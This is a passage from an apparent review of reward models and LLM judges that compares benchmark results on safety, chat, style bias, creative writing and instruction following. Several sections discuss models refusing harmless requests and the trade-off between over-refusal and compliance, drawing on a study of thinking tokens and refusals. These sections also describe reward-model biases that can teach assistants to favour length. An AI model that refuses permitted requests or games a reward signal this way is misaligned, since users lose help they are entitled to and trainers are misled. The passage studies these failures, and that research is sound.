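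Thinking also brings a small safety gain in other languages. Jayarao and colleagues ran the 4-billion-parameter judge on a fifth of M-RewardBench, a translated version of RewardBench. Thinking raised the judge's average Safety score from 78.6% to 83.0%, while its Reasoning score rose by 20.3 points. The Safety score improved in all 23 language versions except Vietnamese.

The smallest judge, at 0.6 billion parameters, is no better than chance with or without thinking, and the rubric lowers its score by 3.8 points. This contradicts Jayarao and colleagues' statement that the rubric is consistently better across model sizes. With the rubric, the share of the judge's replies without a verdict in the required format rose from 2.8% to 5.8%, which could account for up to 3 points of the drop. A model this small may not be able to follow the longer instructions.

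### Applying a policy

Jayarao and colleagues explain the Safety results by calling safety evaluation a "policy-driven task". Suppose a user asks for the side effects of mixing two medicines. A judge can reason at length about curiosity, medical need and possible misuse without being able to determine whether the developer wants the assistant to answer. A sentence from the developer's policy would settle that question. In mathematics, by contrast, the judge can derive what it needs from the problem.

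Several results fit this explanation. Combining several verdicts raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's Safety score by only 0.3 points, which suggests that its mistakes are mostly not random. A judge that consistently applies the wrong policy would repeat the same mistakes. Labelled examples, which show a policy without stating it, raised Safety by 7.5 to 10.2 points at the three sizes, but Reasoning by at most 2.1. They helped even the smallest judge, which neither thinking nor the rubric had helped.

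*RM-R1* reports that OpenAI's o3, one of the stronger models whose judgments the paper used for training, tended to overemphasise helpfulness at the expense of safety, even though it did better on harder tasks. This suggests that a strong reasoner can weigh helpfulness and safety differently from the people who labelled the data.

But the rubric experiment is a weaker test of the explanation than it seems, because the rubrics supply most of the answer. Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each of the five parts of RewardBench Safety. In the rubric for dangerous requests, they wrote "refusal required" and told the judge to penalise harmful instructions. In the rubric for harmless prompts that sound alarming, they wrote "must respond" and told the judge to penalise needless refusals. The judge therefore doesn't have to decide whether the request is harmful, which is the hard part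 of the task. If one answer refuses and the other complies, it only has to identify the refusal.

A developer would have to sort incoming requests into harmful and harmless ones before using these rubrics, so the 95.3% is better read as the accuracy of a small judge that has already been told whether to refuse. The written guide that Yue and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash on RewardBench 2 has a related problem. The more cautious answer always wins in the benchmark's Safety category, so a guide that simply favoured refusals would have done well.

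The labelled examples are better evidence, unless they all came from the same part of the benchmark as the item being judged. In that case, seven examples in which the refusal wins would hint at the answer almost as strongly as the rubric does.

J1's results are harder to reconcile with the policy explanation. Its training data had no set devoted to safety, but its Safety score rose by 14 points. Some of the WildChat prompts may have called for refusals, and the judge may have learned a policy from them indirectly. Alternatively, the starting model may already have had a reasonable policy that training made it apply more reliably, which would mean that the lack of a policy was not the only problem.

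One could separate these possibilities by giving a judge a single policy that covers both kinds of request and letting it decide which rule applies, once with thinking and once without. Jayarao and colleagues tested the rubric only with thinking off, so their results don't show whether the rubric and thinking would work better together. It seems plausible that they would, because applying a general rule to an unusual request takes some reasoning. Measuring two separate error rates would also show whether the policy had made the judge more accurate or just more cautious.

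### RMB's different ranking

The models rank differently on RMB's harmlessness pairs than on the other two benchmarks. GPT-4o is right on 81.4% of the pairs, compared with 75.9% and 72.1% for the two Skywork models from 2024. With 7,064 pairs, those gaps are far larger than chance would explain. RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B also beats both Skywork models. INF-ORM, the best scalar model on RewardBench Safety, is right on only 76.7% of the RMB pairs.

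This is evidence against a general rule that scalar models are better at safety, but it doesn't support a rule that generative judges are better. Starling-RM-34B, another scalar model, scores 79.5%, less than 2 points behind GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a prompted judge, is near the bottom with 66.1%.

The labels may favour GPT-4o because they come from GPT-4, an earlier model from the same company. GPT-4o agrees with them more often than human annotators, who agreed with 78.0% of the labels in a sample. However, standards shared with GPT-4 can't explain everything, because Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct also beats the early Skywork models, with 78.9%.

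RMB's choice of pairs may be part of the reason. It limits the gap between the two ratings, which excludes the starkest contrasts, such as a firm refusal rated highest paired with full instructions rated lowest. A preference for refusals helps little when both answers refuse or both help a little. The judge then has to weigh how much harm each answer could do, and a written comparison may help with that.

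Newer scalar models have overtaken GPT-4o on RMB's best-of-N lists. On the harmlessness lists, GPT-4o and RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B both score 68.2%, and the two early Skywork models score 60.3% and 56.1%. Liu and colleagues report 82.8% for their second-generation model with 8 billion parameters. Even the smallest model in that series, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 69.1%.

These list scores can't be compared directly with the pair scores above, but the overall RMB score allows an indirect comparison because it averages two list scores and two pair scores. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scores 86.4% overall, which implies that its pair scores for helpfulness and harmlessness average about 90%. Its harmlessness pair score could be below GPT-4o's 81.4% only if it got more than 99% of the helpfulness pairs right.

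The first and second Skywork generations are both scalar, so GPT-4o's earlier lead doesn't show that a judge needs to write text to compare harms. The later Skywork models learned from 26 million curated pairs, many of them labeled with help from language models. This training may have taught them the standards behind RMB's labels, much as Land and Bikel suspect for other benchmarks. If so, the 82.8% score would be a less reliable guide to a developer's own safety policy, but GPT-4o would still not be ahead.

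### Judging and answering

Assistants face a related decision when they receive a dangerous request, and many developers expect thinking to help them make it. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested this on four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The study used 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones, and measured separately how often the models answered harmful prompts and how often they refused harmless ones.

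One study sampled 32 responses to each prompt with thinking and 32 without, and compared whether the majority complied or refused. Depending on the model and the type of prompt, 70% to 97% of these majority decisions stayed the same. With thinking, no model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi-4 refused fewer harmless requests but complied with more harmful ones, and gpt-oss did the reverse.

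Ri and colleagues also found that whether the models would refuse was largely determined before they wrote any reasoning. A simple classifier using the model's internal state at the first token of its thinking could predict whether the final response would be a refusal, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. The first token itself predicted refusals poorly, so the information was in the internal state, not the visible text.

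Another experiment cut the thinking off after its first 20% and sampled eight final responses from that point. The responses nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. Later in the thinking, the model often appeared to reconsider, switching from reasons for refusing to reasons for helping, but about 74% of these switches came when the outcome was already almost certain.

These results don't carry over directly to judges. An assistant has only the request, while a judge also has two answers and can check whether either contains usable instructions. A judge can also choose an answer without writing anything harmful. A model that refuses too readily as an assistant might still correctly choose the helpful answer to a question about a video game.

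However, it is also unclear whether thinking made the Qwen3 judges more accurate or only more inclined to prefer refusals. Jayarao and colleagues report one Safety score for harmful and harmless prompts combined, and about two-thirds of those prompts call for a refusal, so a general shift toward refusals could raise the score. Suppose thinking made the 4-billion-parameter judge switch to the refusal on 10% of all prompts, changing the verdict each time. It would correct 49 of the 490 harmful items and introduce errors on 25 of the 250 harmless ones, a net gain of 3.2 points. The actual figures were about 46 corrections, 20 new errors and a gain of 3.5 points.

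A shift towards refusals could account for nearly all of the gain from thinking, but the published figures are equally consistent with a real improvement. Ri and colleagues found that the larger Qwen3-8B shifted away from refusals when it answered requests itself, which is some reason to doubt that smaller models in the same family became more cautious as judges. Separate accuracies for the 490 harmful and 250 harmless prompts would show which explanation is correct.

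## Chat, hard chat and style

Chat prompts have no answer key, and results tables use "chat" to cover at least three abilities. A reward model may have to identify the flawed answer, predict which of two sound answers people will prefer, or ignore length and formatting that add nothing. It can be good at one of these and poor at another. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a scalar model, scores 91.0% on RewardBench's Chat Hard category but 64.2% on the human votes in PPE Preference. On RM-Bench, it scores 44.8% when the wrong answer is the more elaborate one, worse than guessing.

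### Finding the flawed answer

The scores for J1 and DeepSeek-R1 below come from Whitehouse and colleagues, and the others from *RM-R1*.

| Model | Kind | RewardBench Chat (358 pairs) | RewardBench Chat Hard (456 pairs) | RM-Bench Chat (129 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | scalar | 95.8 | 91.4 | 69.5 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 96.6 | 91.0 | 66.3 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | scalar | 99.2 | 69.5 | 61.7 |
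| GPT-4o | prompted judge | 96.1 | 76.1 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | prompted, reasons by default | 95.3 | 83.6 | – |
| J1-Llama-70B | trained reasoning judge | 96.1 | 90.1 | – |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | trained reasoning judge | 95.3 | 83.1 | 75.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B | trained reasoning judge | 95.3 | 80.3 | 74.2 |

RewardBench's plain Chat category no longer separates good reward models from mediocre ones. InternLM2-7B-Reward has the best Chat score but scores 30 points lower on Chat Hard.

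On Chat Hard, the two best scalar models and J1-Llama-70B are within 1.3 points of each other, which is less than the margin of error of almost 4 points. DeepSeek-R1 and the RM-R1 judges score 7 to 11 points lower, a gap too large to be due to chance. Long reasoning is therefore not enough to get a top score, although turning thinking on helped the larger Qwen3 judges here.

J1's training data probably explain its lead over the other reasoning judges. In most of its training pairs, the worse answer responds to an altered version of the user's instruction, as bad answers in Chat Hard typically do. This training raised the 70-billion-parameter model from 77.4% to 90.1% and the 8-billion-parameter one from 46.1% to 80.3%. EvalPlanner, which learned from the same pairs by a different method, scores 89.5% with 70 billion parameters and 84.0% with 8 billion. The scalar models' scores also call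 for caution, because *RM-R1* marks the 2024 Skywork models for possible contamination, meaning that their training data may overlap with the test.

Having a judge write its own rubric adds little here. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in *RM-R1* from 74.3% to 81.5% on Chat Hard. Rubrics and the remaining training steps added another 1.6 points, well within the margin of error.

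One of the paper's examples shows that a judge can rightly prioritize accuracy in its rubric but still need medical knowledge to apply it. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A lists eleven, including jaundice, swollen hands and feet, and vision loss. Answer B explains the disease and describes seven. A judge trained only with reinforcement learning wrote a rubric about relevance, coverage and clarity and chose A. The full RM-R1 judge gave accuracy 40% of the weight and chose B, the correct choice according to the paper, partly because it considered vision loss atypical. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina, so vision loss belongs on the list. B also leaves out jaundice and swelling, which are common signs, and includes dark patches on the hands and feet, which are not.

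RM-Bench's Chat category depends more on factual knowledge, because its bad answers contain a planted factual error. The two RM-R1 judges in the table score 5 to 9 points higher than the best scalar models from 2024, but with only 129 prompts, the margin of error is about 11 points. The category score also reflects both fact-checking and the ability to ignore style, since the wrong answer is the more elaborate one in a third of the comparisons.

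A scalar model has the highest RM-Bench Chat score in either *RM-R1* or the HelpSteer3 paper, at 86.2%. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained it on the multilingual part of their preference data. A second scalar model, trained from the same starting model with the same loss but on English data, scores 75.4%, level with RM-R1. In this category, the change of data made a bigger difference than the choice between the RM-R1 judges and the scalar models of 2024.

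### Agreeing with voters

Each label in PPE Preference is one Chatbot Arena visitor's vote between two answers, and both answers may be sound. The Skywork and INF-ORM scores below come from Liu and colleagues, and the other scores come from Whitehouse and colleagues.

| Model | Kind | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 77.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | scalar | 70.6 |
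| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | scalar | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | prompted, reasons by default | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | prompted judge | 67.1 |
| J1-Llama-70B | trained reasoning judge | 66.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 64.2 |

DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter scalar model is level with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and reasons before every verdict. J1-Llama-70B is 2 points behind the scalar model, slightly more than the margin of error of about 1.3 points for the 10,200 pairs that Whitehouse and colleagues used.

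The same results allow a more direct test of reasoning, because three of the models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and learned to reason at length in different ways. DeepSeek's version learned to imitate R1's reasoning, while EvalPlanner and J1 learned to reason about verdicts.

| Model | PPE Preference (human votes) | PPE Correctness (automatic checks) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 65.9 | 65.7 |
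| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 66.1 | 71.1 |
| EvalPlanner-Llama-70B | 65.6 | 70.2 |
| J1-Llama-70B | 66.3 | 72.9 |

All three gained between 4.5 and 7.2 points on answers that a program can check, but none moved by more than 0.4 points on human votes. The claim about checkable answers predicts this difference, and agreement with voters is the only one of the three chat abilities that supports the claim. Reasoning adds nothing measurable at this size, and scalar models do at least as well without it.

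Two visitors can disagree about the same pair, so even a model that always knew the majority's preference would miss some items. But 66% is not close to that limit, since the two newer Skywork models score 70.6% and 77.3%, so reasoning could have raised the score. The Skywork models learned more about the voters from preference data.

The pattern is also weaker in small models. J1's training raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama by 3.9 points on human votes and 4.5 on checked answers. The original model's verdicts often changed with the order of the answers, so almost any training as a judge might have made it more consistent on both.

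### How far to trust the 77.3%

The 77.3% is an outlier even among Skywork's own models. The Qwen3 version has the same number of parameters, and Liu and colleagues trained it on the same 26 million pairs, but it scores 6.7 points lower. The Llama version leads by even more on RM-Bench, 92.8% to 82.6%. Land and Bikel's work on wrong labels had already raised the possibility that the Llama version saw benchmark data in training. Its training pairs came from more than 40 public sources, which could include published Chatbot Arena votes. Training on votes from similar voters would be legitimate unless they included the test votes themselves.

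Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, which compared ten scalar models on the answers those models disagreed about most. They rewrote 1,000 prompts from six existing benchmarks, collected five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models, and scored them with every reward model. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, they kept the ten comparisons with the largest disagreement and asked Claude Sonnet 4 which answer was better. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 came last, agreeing with Claude on 24.9% of its comparisons, while the older Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first with 91.6%.

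The 24.9% agreement rate does not mean that the model is wrong about three-quarters of ordinary prompts. The ten agreement rates average 50%, as one would expect if exactly one of the two models in each comparison agreed with Claude, so a higher rate for one model means lower rates for others. The method also rescales each model's scores by its highest and lowest values. A few extreme scores would shrink most of the gaps between a model's scores, and its comparisons would then tend to be those about which its opponent was most confident. This could penalise a model for the shape of its score distribution. Claude's verdicts may also be wrong, and many of the prompts concern mathematics, code or general knowledge.

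Even so, this model finished behind a much older and smaller DeBERTa model on new prompts, which should not happen to a model that leads seven benchmarks. For chat, the Qwen3 version's 70.6% is the safer estimate of how well models trained on the Skywork data perform. It is still 2.6 points above DeepSeek-R1, about twice the margin of error.

### Length and formatting

The three styles of each RM-Bench answer are short, long, and long with markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. The benchmark sorts the nine comparisons for each prompt into three levels:

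| | Wrong answer short | Wrong answer long | Wrong answer long, with markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer long** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer long, with markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

"Hard" refers to style, not the difficulty of the question. The content of the right and wrong answers is meant to stay the same across all nine comparisons, so a reward model that ignored style would have about the same accuracy at every level.

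The last column below shows a model's error rate on the Hard level divided by its error rate on the Easy level. The two scalar models from NVIDIA are those of Wang and colleagues, the Skywork-V2 scores come from Liu and colleagues, and the others from *RM-R1*.

| Model | Kind | Easy | Normal | Hard | Hard errors ÷ Easy errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 91.8 | 76.1 | 44.8 | 6.7 |
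| NVIDIA, English data | scalar | 92.1 | 85.7 | 71.1 | 3.7 |
| NVIDIA, multilingual data | scalar | 86.5 | 85.4 | 80.0 | 1.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | prompted judge | 83.4 | 75.6 | 58.7 | 2.5 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B | reasoning judge | 75.9 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 1.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-32B | reasoning judge | 89.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 | 2.2 |

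INF-ORM loses 47 points between Easy and Hard, while the larger RM-R1 judge loses 13. Liu and colleagues report a smaller drop for INF-ORM, from 92.1% to 54.0%, but that is still 38 points. Based on these models, scalar reward models appear far more susceptible to style than reasoning judges.

The newer scalar models change this. Skywork-V2 loses only 10.5 points and has the highest Hard score in the table. Its drop is small partly because it makes few errors overall, and its error rate still rises 4.5-fold, from 3.0% to 13.5%. The larger RM-R1 judge makes more errors at both levels, but its error rate rises only 2.2-fold when the wrong answers are elaborate. Hard accuracy is the more useful figure for picking the best of several answers. The ratio between the two error rates also matters when an assistant trains against the reward model for thousands of steps, because errors that all favour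 longer answers teach the assistant to write longer answers.

RM-Bench's difficulty levels cover all four of its categories, so they do not measure chat alone. A judge that has solved a math problem does not need to rely on the length of the answers. The smaller RM-R1 judge loses only 8 points between Easy and Hard, but it scores 83.9% in Math and 64.0% in Chat. The small drop is probably due more to its math ability than to its ability to judge chat responses.

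### Where a preference for length comes from

Wang and colleagues' two scalar models show how much the training data matter. Both use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the same loss. Their accuracies in five of the nine comparisons were:

| Right answer | Wrong answer | English data | Multilingual data |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | short | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| short | long | 59.8 | 78.3 |
| short | long, with markdown | 54.9 | 76.7 |
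| long | long | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| long | long, with markdown | 75.8 | 79.8 |

When both answers are short, the models are equally good. Lengthening only the wrong answer costs the English-trained model 24.8 points and the other one 6.4. Adding markdown to a long wrong answer costs less, between 1.6 and 7.5 points, so length is the larger problem for both. (The English-trained model's three Hard comparisons average 63.5% here, against 71.1% in the main results, so the two sets of figures evidently weight the prompts differently.)

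The two datasets differ in more than language. The multilingual answers average 1,157 characters, compared with 1,700 to 2,101 in the three English parts. The annotators for the multilingual data came from a different company and expressed milder preferences. Any of these could have produced the difference. A model trained on both datasets scored 71.9% on the Hard level, barely above the English-trained model.

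Instructions to annotators probably also contribute. Wang and colleagues asked annotators comparing programs to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A scalar model trained only on those comparisons scored 94.0% on the Easy level and 52.2% on the Hard level.

*RM-R1* provides a similar comparison of three 13-billion-parameter Tulu models, each trained with DPO on 60,000 preference pairs from a different collection. The one trained on Nectar, where GPT-4 ranked the answers, falls from 86.7% on Easy to 25.4% on Hard. The one trained on pairs from Stack Exchange falls from 79.5% to 37.2%. The third, trained on HH-RLHF, an older set labelled by crowd workers, rises from 53.6% to 69.6%. It seems to favour short, plain answers, which is also a bias, but a table with only Hard results would make it look like a strength.

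The drop from Easy to Hard also depends on model size. The Qwen3 models in the Skywork-V2 series were all trained on the same pairs, and their drop shrinks from 35.5 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 21.8 at 8 billion. Writing an assessment first does not remove the preference for style. The generative judges that Wang and colleagues trained on the English and multilingual data still lost 18.4 and 15.6 points from Easy to Hard.

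A reward model that resists style does not automatically train the better assistant. Wang and colleagues used three scalar models to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested the results on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests:

| Reward model used in training | RM-Bench Hard | Assistant's Arena Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original assistant) | – | 62.4 |
| Multilingual data | 80.0 | 69.8 |
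| English data | 71.1 | 87.0 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 48.0 | 80.7 |

The most style-resistant reward model gave the smallest improvement. The same order held on MT Bench and WildBench, two other tests of general assistance. Language models score all three tests, and they may give higher scores to long, well-formatted answers. Each assistant was also trained on prompts from its own reward model's training data, so one was trained mostly on non-English prompts but tested largely in English. The experiment therefore doesn't show that sensitivity to style is useful, but it is a good reason not to choose a reward model for a chat assistant by its Hard score alone.

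### Long answers

Length is harder to treat as mere style when the user wants a report. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on answers that mostly run to thousands of tokens. In four categories, the reward model has to find the one better answer among four. One of these is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the assistant answers from documents supplied with the question. In the fifth category, Reasoning, the reward model compares a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, so guessing is right 50% of the time instead of 25%.

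| Model | Kind | QA (227) | RAG (239) | Chat (332) | Writing (328) | Reasoning (458) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | scalar | 59.7 | 77.5 | 78.3 | 81.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-70B-SFT-RM-RB2 | scalar | 59.7 | 74.0 | 81.2 | 83.1 | 69.2 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 60.2 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 79.7 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | prompted judge | 58.0 | 70.6 | 80.5 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
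| Claude Opus 4 | prompted judge | 57.1 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | prompted judge | 58.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 90.2 |

The best scalar model in the table beats the best judge in QA, RAG, Chat and Writing, but each lead is smaller than the margin of error. In Reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash leads the table's best scalar model by 18 points, far more than chance would explain, which fits the claim about checkable answers well. Huang and colleagues credit the written reasoning, but judges' general advantage over scalar models is smaller than Gemini's score suggests. Skywork's 3-billion-parameter V2 model, for example, scores 78.7% in Reasoning, level with GPT-4.1.

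The table leaves out the Skywork-V2 models because some of their scores look wrong. Huang and colleagues give them 87.5% and 85.9% in QA, where no other model exceeds 61.1%, and their category scores do not add up to their overall scores.

Language models produced the labels in every category except Reasoning. GPT-4o wrote criteria for each prompt and scored the answers against them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then confirmed each choice. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) object in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* that this is circular and may favour certain judges. The objection is reasonable, but GPT-4o gained little from helping to create the labels. When asked to pick the best of four answers directly, it scored 59.1% in Chat and 56.9% in Writing, more than 15 points below the best scalar models.

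Length may be a bigger problem for this benchmark. The better answers are longer on average in every category, such as 2,779 tokens against 2,090 in Writing. Huang and colleagues argue that detail is a virtue in long answers. That is often true, but they report no score for a rule that always picks the longest answer, so it is unclear how much of the scalar models' success such a rule could match. A model that fails RM-Bench's Hard level, as INF-ORM does, may benefit here from the same preference for longer answers.

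Huang and colleagues also planted errors in answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, about one per thousand tokens, and tested GPT-4o as a generative judge against Skywork's 2024 scalar model with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o's accuracy fell as the answers got longer and was lowest for errors in the middle. The Skywork model was less affected by length, but it detected errors near the end better than errors near the beginning. They also trained both kinds of model on pairs of different lengths. The scalar models performed about equally well whatever length they had trained on, while the generative judges did better after training on long answers.

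Judges that specialise in comparing two answers can also fail to give a valid verdict when there are more than two. With four answers to choose from, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork critic gave no valid verdict on 68.8% of the items.

### Creative writing

*Beyond Correctness* (2025), the ByteDance paper that introduced WritingPreferenceBench, provides the strongest evidence that reasoning helps when there is no answer key. The benchmark has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of creative texts. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and a filter removed texts with serious errors of grammar, fact or instruction following. Trained annotators then rated the rest from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional effect. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the ratings differed by at least one point.

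| Model | Kind | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B | reasoning judge | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-14B | reasoning judge | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-7B | reasoning judge | 81.8 | 73.3 |

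The paper's summary contrasts 52.7% for scalar models with 81.8% for generative ones. The first figure is an average over four models and two languages, but the second is a single judge's score in English. The reasoning judges' six scores average 64.6%, which reduces the gap from 29 points to 12.

Most of that gap comes from one judge, RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-7B. In English, the other 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge, which also reasons before its verdict, scores 25 points lower, and the 14-billion-parameter judge is level with RM-Mistral-7B, a scalar model. Something other than reasoning must account for RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-7B's success. Its middling scores on other chat tests, such as 66.6% on RM-Bench Chat, don't explain what that is.

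The scalar side of the comparison is also weak. AceMath-7B-RM is a reward model for mathematics, so it is an odd choice for judging poetry. Its English scores are identical to those of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B in seven of the eight genres, so at least one of the two rows probably contains a copying error. None of the scalar models is from Skywork's second generation.

The paper also describes wild swings between genres, with individual models ranging from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both extremes are scores for Chinese poetry, which seems to contain only 11 pairs, since nearly all its scores are multiples of one eleventh. The two scores correspond to 2 and 9 correct choices. A model that guessed would get 2 or fewer right, or 9 or more, about 7% of the time, so a few such results are to be expected with seven models and several genres this small.

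General-purpose models do poorly on the benchmark even when they reason. The 14 prompted judges in *Beyond Correctness* average 53.9%, and the paper found no advantage for those that reason at length, such as OpenAI's o3. Chen and colleagues tested newer models on 263 of the pairs, presenting each pair in both orders. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 58.4% and GLM-5.1 59.1%. Qwen3-32B scored 61.6% with thinking off and 63.9% with it on, a difference within the margin of error.

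A rubric did not help much with creative writing either. It raised GPT-5.2's score by 4.6 points, but the other six judge configurations changed by between −1.3 and 0. On 200 Chinese research reports, a rubric raised the scores of the same seven configurations from 38–60% to 69–72%. Part of that gain may come from fewer ties. The judges rated each report separately, and a tie counted as an error unless the experts had also given equal ratings. Adding up marks for several criteria produces fewer ties than giving one overall mark. The creative writing test had no such ties because the judges compared two texts directly.

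## Instruction following, factuality and equally good answers

Three categories of RewardBench 2 give neither kind of model a consistent lead. Malik and colleagues report these scores for precise instructions, factual accuracy and questions with several right answers:

| Model | Kind | Precise Instruction Following (160) | Factuality (475) | Ties (102) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 66.3 | 84.6 | 81.2 |
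| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | scalar | 50.0 | 79.9 | 72.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | scalar | 41.9 | 81.3 | 88.3 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 41.9 | 74.1 | 86.2 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | listed as a judge | 54.4 | 87.2 | 90.1 |
| LMUnit-Llama3.1-70B | listed as a judge | 48.8 | 84.6 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | prompted judge | 61.9 | 75.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | prompted judge | 41.9 | 82.7 | 83.7 |
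| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | prompted judge | 54.4 | 73.3 | 67.2 |

A scalar model and a prompted judge have the two highest scores on precise instructions. They are 4.4 points apart, well within the margin of about 10. Differences within each kind are much larger. Among the prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Claude Opus 4 by 20 points, and among the scalar models, Skywork's Llama model leads its Qwen3 model of the same size by 16.

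### Rules that a program can check

Each prompt in Precise Instruction Following is a question with a rule attached. One example is a request for the root meaning of "politics" with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The wrong answers explain the Greek origin correctly but leave some sentences without an emoji, which a short program can detect. If reasoning helps wherever a program can check the answer, generative judges should easily outperform scalar reward models here.

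Generative judges do badly, and so do most scalar models, which score between 35% and 46%. A scalar model processes the whole answer once and has to detect a detail that changes almost nothing else in the text. In its training pairs, the choice between the two answers probably seldom depended on such a detail.

A generative judge can check an answer sentence by sentence, but it has no code to run and must read every sentence correctly. If it misreads one sentence in fifty, it has a 33% chance of seeing a violation in a correct answer of 20 sentences. Rules about letters are even harder to check, because language models read text in chunks of several letters.

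Skill at judging mathematics doesn't carry over to judging whether answers follow precise instructions. Yue and colleagues tested RRM-32B, a reasoning judge that scores 76.7% on RewardBench 2's Math category, and it got 35.0% on precise instructions. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge built on DeepSeek's model got 61.5% on Math and 21.7% on precise instructions, no better than guessing. These scores come from only 60 held-out items, but the gaps of about 40 points are far too large to be due to chance.

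On IFEval, the instruction-following part of PPE Correctness, J1-Llama-70B and DeepSeek's scalar model both get 66% to 67% of pairs right. This is no better than the 41.9% that several models score on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the correct answer over three wrong ones. A model that gets 67% of pairs right would do that on only about 30% of prompts, if its errors were independent.

J1 scores 67.2% on IFEval with either one verdict or 32. The highest IFEval score that Whitehouse and colleagues list is 70.4%, for DeepSeek's generative judge when a second reward model helps to combine 32 assessments. The same judge scores 59.8% with a single assessment. It is hard to say why its IFEval score rose by more than 10 points when its scores on the other four PPE tasks rose by only 0.7 to 3.3. Some of the gain may come from breaking ties.

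FollowBenchEval tests several rules at once. One of its prompts asks for a one-sentence summary of a dialogue in under 15 words, including the word "stuff". It has 205 pairs and uses the same both-orders rule as JudgeBench. Whitehouse and colleagues tested only judges on it:

| Judge | How it learned to reason | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | no further training | 52.2 |
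| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | imitating R1's general reasoning | 54.6 |
| EvalPlanner-Llama-70B | training to judge | 65.4 |
| J1-Llama-70B | training to judge | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | general reasoning | 71.7 |

General reasoning added 2.4 points to the 70-billion-parameter Llama, well within the margin of error, while J1's training added 17.1. At 8 billion parameters, general reasoning did raise the score, from 30.2% to 40.9%, but J1's training raised it more, to 48.3%. The altered-instruction pairs in the training data of EvalPlanner and J1 are close to what this benchmark tests. The comparison includes no scalar model, so it can't show whether scalar models or generative judges are better at the task.

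A developer who knows the rule in advance should use a program to check it. In the summary example, a program can count the words and look for "stuff", but a reward model still has to judge whether the sentence summarises the dialogue. The developer should therefore discard answers that break the rule first, then rank the rest with a reward model.

The program that checks whether answers follow instructions shouldn't choose the winner alone. Land and Bikel found that a fifth of these RewardBench 2 items have doubtful labels, which shows how often an answer that follows its instructions can still be poor. Malik and colleagues themselves dropped the strictest rules, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, because following them ruined the answers.

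Checking natural language with programs also takes care. An emoji checker must detect where sentences end, which is not obvious in a bulleted list. If users write their own rules, each rule must first be translated into code. A vague request such as "keep it friendly" can't be translated this way, so the reward model alone has to judge whether a response follows it.

### Facts that reasoning can't supply

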